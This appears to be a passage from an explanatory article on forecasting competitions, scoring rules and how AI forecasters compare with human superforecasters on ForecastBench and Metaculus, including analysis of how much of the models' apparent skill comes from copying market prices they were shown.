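Both winning methods learned from thousands of series together. Five years of monthly figures include each month only five times, so a flexible model fitted to them can easily treat chance variation as a seasonal pattern. Fitting the model to thousands of similar series makes that error much less likely. The later rounds therefore showed that complex methods can improve forecasts when there is enough related data to fit them, without refuting the early warning about complexity.

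The sixth competition was fully live. Every month for a year, contestants gave the probability that each of 100 shares and funds would have a return in the top fifth of the group, the next fifth, and so on. Most teams scored worse than a constant forecast of 20% for each fifth.

### Forecasting COVID-19 deaths

From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from dozens of research groups and combined them into a single forecast, called the ensemble. For deaths in each state and week, a group gave 23 quantiles, which make up a median and 11 intervals.

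The weighted interval score turns all of these into one number. Let m be the median forecast, y the outcome, and ISₖ the interval score for the k-th of K intervals. The score is

(½|y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × ISₖ) / (K + ½)

The weight αₖ/2 cancels the factor of 2/α in the interval score's penalty. An outcome ten deaths outside an interval therefore adds ten to the sum, whether the interval is 50% or 95%. The score is proper because each of its parts is, and with many intervals it approximates the CRPS.

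Suppose a group's median is 100 deaths, its 50% interval is 80 to 120, and its 90% interval is 50 to 150. If 100 people die, the score is (0 + 10 + 5) / 2.5 = 6. If 170 die, it is (35 + 60 + 25) / 2.5 = 48.

The Hub also entered a baseline model, which predicted the same number of deaths as in the latest week, with a spread based on past weekly changes. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 27 models with this baseline up to October 2021. About a third of them failed to beat it. The ensemble was more consistently accurate than any of the models it combined.

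Groups joined at different times and skipped some weeks, so a simple average score would have favoured any group that missed the worst waves. Cramer and colleagues instead compared each pair of models on the forecasts both had made, then combined the results.

Combining forecasts helps because errors in opposite directions cancel. If 500 people die and two models predicted 400 and 620, their errors are 100 and 120, but the average of their forecasts is off by only 10. Under the weighted interval score, averaging the models' quantiles never gives a worse score than the average of the models' scores. This explains why an ensemble beats a typical member. For most of the period, the Hub instead took the median of the quantiles, which is less affected by a few extreme forecasts but lacks this guarantee. The ensemble could come first overall because the accuracy of individual models varied so much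 between states, weeks and horizons that none was consistently the best.

The forecasts were public in advance and covered the whole country for 18 months, so this is strong evidence for combining models. But it comes from one epidemic, and deaths rose and fell together in many states, so there were far fewer independent tests than forecasts. Deaths also follow infections by several weeks, which gave forecasters a warning they would not have had when forecasting infections.

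### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

In ForecastBench, a contest run by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute, AI systems give probabilities for 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Software uses public data to generate half of them, called dataset questions, such as whether the Philippines will have more riots than its recent average. The other half, called market questions, come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. An example is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The two halves count equally towards the overall score.

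Superforecasters answered a set of these questions in July 2024, but newer models have answered entirely different ones. Comparing their raw Brier scores would therefore mix up differences in skill with differences in question difficulty. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe a difficulty-adjusted Brier score in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, which adjusts for this in two ways.

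For a market question, the method subtracts the market's own Brier score from the forecaster's. For dataset questions, it treats each score as the sum of one number for the forecaster and another for the question, and estimates both from all the scores together. Suppose an older model scores 0.10 on question 1 and 0.20 on question 2, while a newer one scores 0.15 on question 2 and 0.25 on question 3. The older model has the better average, but the newer one did better by 0.05 on question 2, the only question they share. The method therefore ranks the newer model first and rates question 3 as 0.10 harder than question 2.

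A chain of such overlaps can connect people who forecast in 2024 with a model from 2026. Every link adds some error, and the method assumes that a hard question is harder by the same amount for everyone. It also assumes that the models in between stay equally good over time, but models forecast less well as their training data ages. The institute therefore excludes models more than a year past their training cutoff when it estimates difficulty.

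In October 2025, the superforecasters led with an adjusted score of 0.081. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had 0.101. Always forecasting 50% would score 0.25, so the superforecasters' score was 68% lower than that and GPT-4.5's was 60% lower. Bastani and colleagues extrapolated the trend and predicted that AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

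The institute then opened the contest to outside teams, whose systems could search the web and combine several models. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, reported that the gap was 0.017 by January 2026. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. One-sided tests of equal accuracy gave p-values of 0.41 for the top system (from Cassi AI), about 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

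These tests may have been too small to detect a real gap. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had outcomes by August 2026, yet these made up half of their overall score. Even if both sides had answered the same 57 questions, and the paired differences had a standard deviation of 0.15 as in the earlier sample-size example, the standard error would be 0.02, as large as the gap in October 2025. The steady improvement over many models is better evidence that AI has caught up than any one of these tests.

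With so many entries, some can rank high by luck, which adds to the uncertainty. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on an early leaderboard of dataset questions, but by mid-April, after more questions had been settled, only one still did. In July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on that leaderboard. The institute waits 50 days before adding a model to the main leaderboard.

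### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment sells a service that competes with AI forecasters, so it has an interest in the result, but its objections are specific enough to check. Its article *Not So Fast*, published about a week after the July announcement, points out that the contest compares the latest AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, while the company's own teams discuss questions and revise their answers. The company's earlier critique, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, adds that the superforecasters had to answer many questions in little time, and that the sources of the dataset questions are now public, so developers can prepare for them.

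The institute had warned that the comparison with human forecasts from 2024 becomes less reliable over time, and said its results fit parity better than a lead for AI. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. That would replace the old human forecasts, but Good Judgment expects the same design weakness unless the forecasters can work in teams. For now, ForecastBench can show that AI has come close to the median of superforecasters' largely separate forecasts, but not how AI compares with a team of superforecasters who have time to debate.

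### How well does a copied price score?

On market questions, ForecastBench shows entrants the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues reported in October 2025 that GPT-4.5 had mostly copied these prices. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them, and 26 of 122 matched exactly. Good Judgment complained that the July announcement did not mention this.

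The pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out what copying is worth. The results use the Brier Index, the scale ForecastBench adopted in March 2026:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √adjusted Brier score)

Here higher is better. A perfect forecaster gets 100, and someone who always says 50% gets 50. The figures for market questions in August 2026 were:

| Forecaster | Brier Index |
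|---|---|
| Institute's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| Institute's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's best system | 76.6 |

Three quarters of the entries on the leaderboard did no better than copying the market price. Most of the apparent skill on market questions therefore comes from the traders. Access to market prices doesn't explain the results of the comparison with humans, because the superforecasters had seen the prices too.

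Dominus also tested each of 527 entries against the market. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Dominus describes the benchmark as the price entrants had been shown, but the calculation uses the later price from the day forecasts were due, which is more accurate and so harder to beat.

Without the correction, the superforecasters beat the market by 0.017 in Brier score and Cassi's system beat it by 0.022. Dominus argues that these two need no correction because other people had already singled them out. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, because the institute had singled it out for scoring well on what must be largely the same questions.

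The institute told Dominus that the market price on the due date is the right standard for systems that can look up that price. Cassi's system makes its own forecast first and then reconsiders if the market price is far from it. This procedure improved an earlier version's score by nearly 0.01. Such a system may be very useful, but only the amount by which it improves on the market price is evidence of its own skill.

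*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that lists the market price as a forecaster, so the models can be compared with it directly. Every model received the same news and prices, so that the results would reflect how well the models reason rather than how well they search. Across 1,367 events, the models adjusted to new information more slowly than the markets as the outcome approached.

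A forecaster's Brier Index can also change over time when their forecasts have not, as when the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August. The calculation adds the market's average score over all questions to each forecaster's lead over the market, and the newer questions had been harder for the market to predict. Comparisons between forecasters should therefore use figures from the same day.

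### Professionals against bots on Metaculus

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has professional forecasters and AI systems, or bots, answer the same questions at almost the same time, so it doesn't need to adjust for differences in question difficulty or rely on old human forecasts. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the contest that ran from January to April 2026. Ten professionals had three days for each of 99 questions, which the organisers drew at random from the bots' questions, and could discuss their forecasts with each other. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes and could not see what the professionals had said.

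Metaculus combined the ten professionals' forecasts into one, and did the same for ten bots. It chose the bots by their scores on the other 198 questions, so lucky scores in the selection could not raise the bots' results in the final comparison. The score for each question is 100 times the difference between the teams' log scores. On a yes-or-no question, a lead of 20 points means the professionals gave the actual outcome about 1.22 times the probability the bots did.

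*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports the latest round. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935.

| Contest | Professionals' average lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 | 0.7 to 21.8 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 | −1.0 to 18.8 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 | 7.0 to 28.3 |
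| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 | 11.4 to 28.6 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | −2.4 to 4.9 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | about −6 to 6.5 |

The last interval was calculated from the p-value, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. The fall from 20.0 to 1.25 is about four times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Wilson found no significant change between spring and summer. The bots have closed most of the gap, but either side could still be ahead by several points. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus's contests as evidence of a large human lead, but the contests showed such a lead only in 2025 and not in either round in 2026.

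Individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, compared with nine of ten in the spring, though individual rankings depend more on luck than team comparisons do. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, far more than the team of the ten best bots did. The Forecast Hub gained from combining dozens of models, but taking the median can't remove errors that most of the models share.

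Bots also compete with the public in the Metaculus Cup. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, reported that a bot was leading the summer Cup on 20 August and that AI held five of the top ten places. Rankings in an open contest depend heavily on who else takes part. In the spring Cup, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, one of Metaculus's own bots ranked 33rd against 1,130 people, in the top 3%. It also ranked 33rd among the 54 forecasters who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, which is below the middle.

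All of these contests use questions that will have a clear answer, and most answers so far have come within months. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) considers AI at least as good as the best humans on such questions, and asks how far this success extends to other kinds. One kind is the conditional forecast, such as how a Democratic victory in the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. If the Democrats lose, nobody can score the forecast of what would have followed a victory. Even if they win, a contest can score the forecast of whether a crash follows, but not of whether the victory made one more likely.
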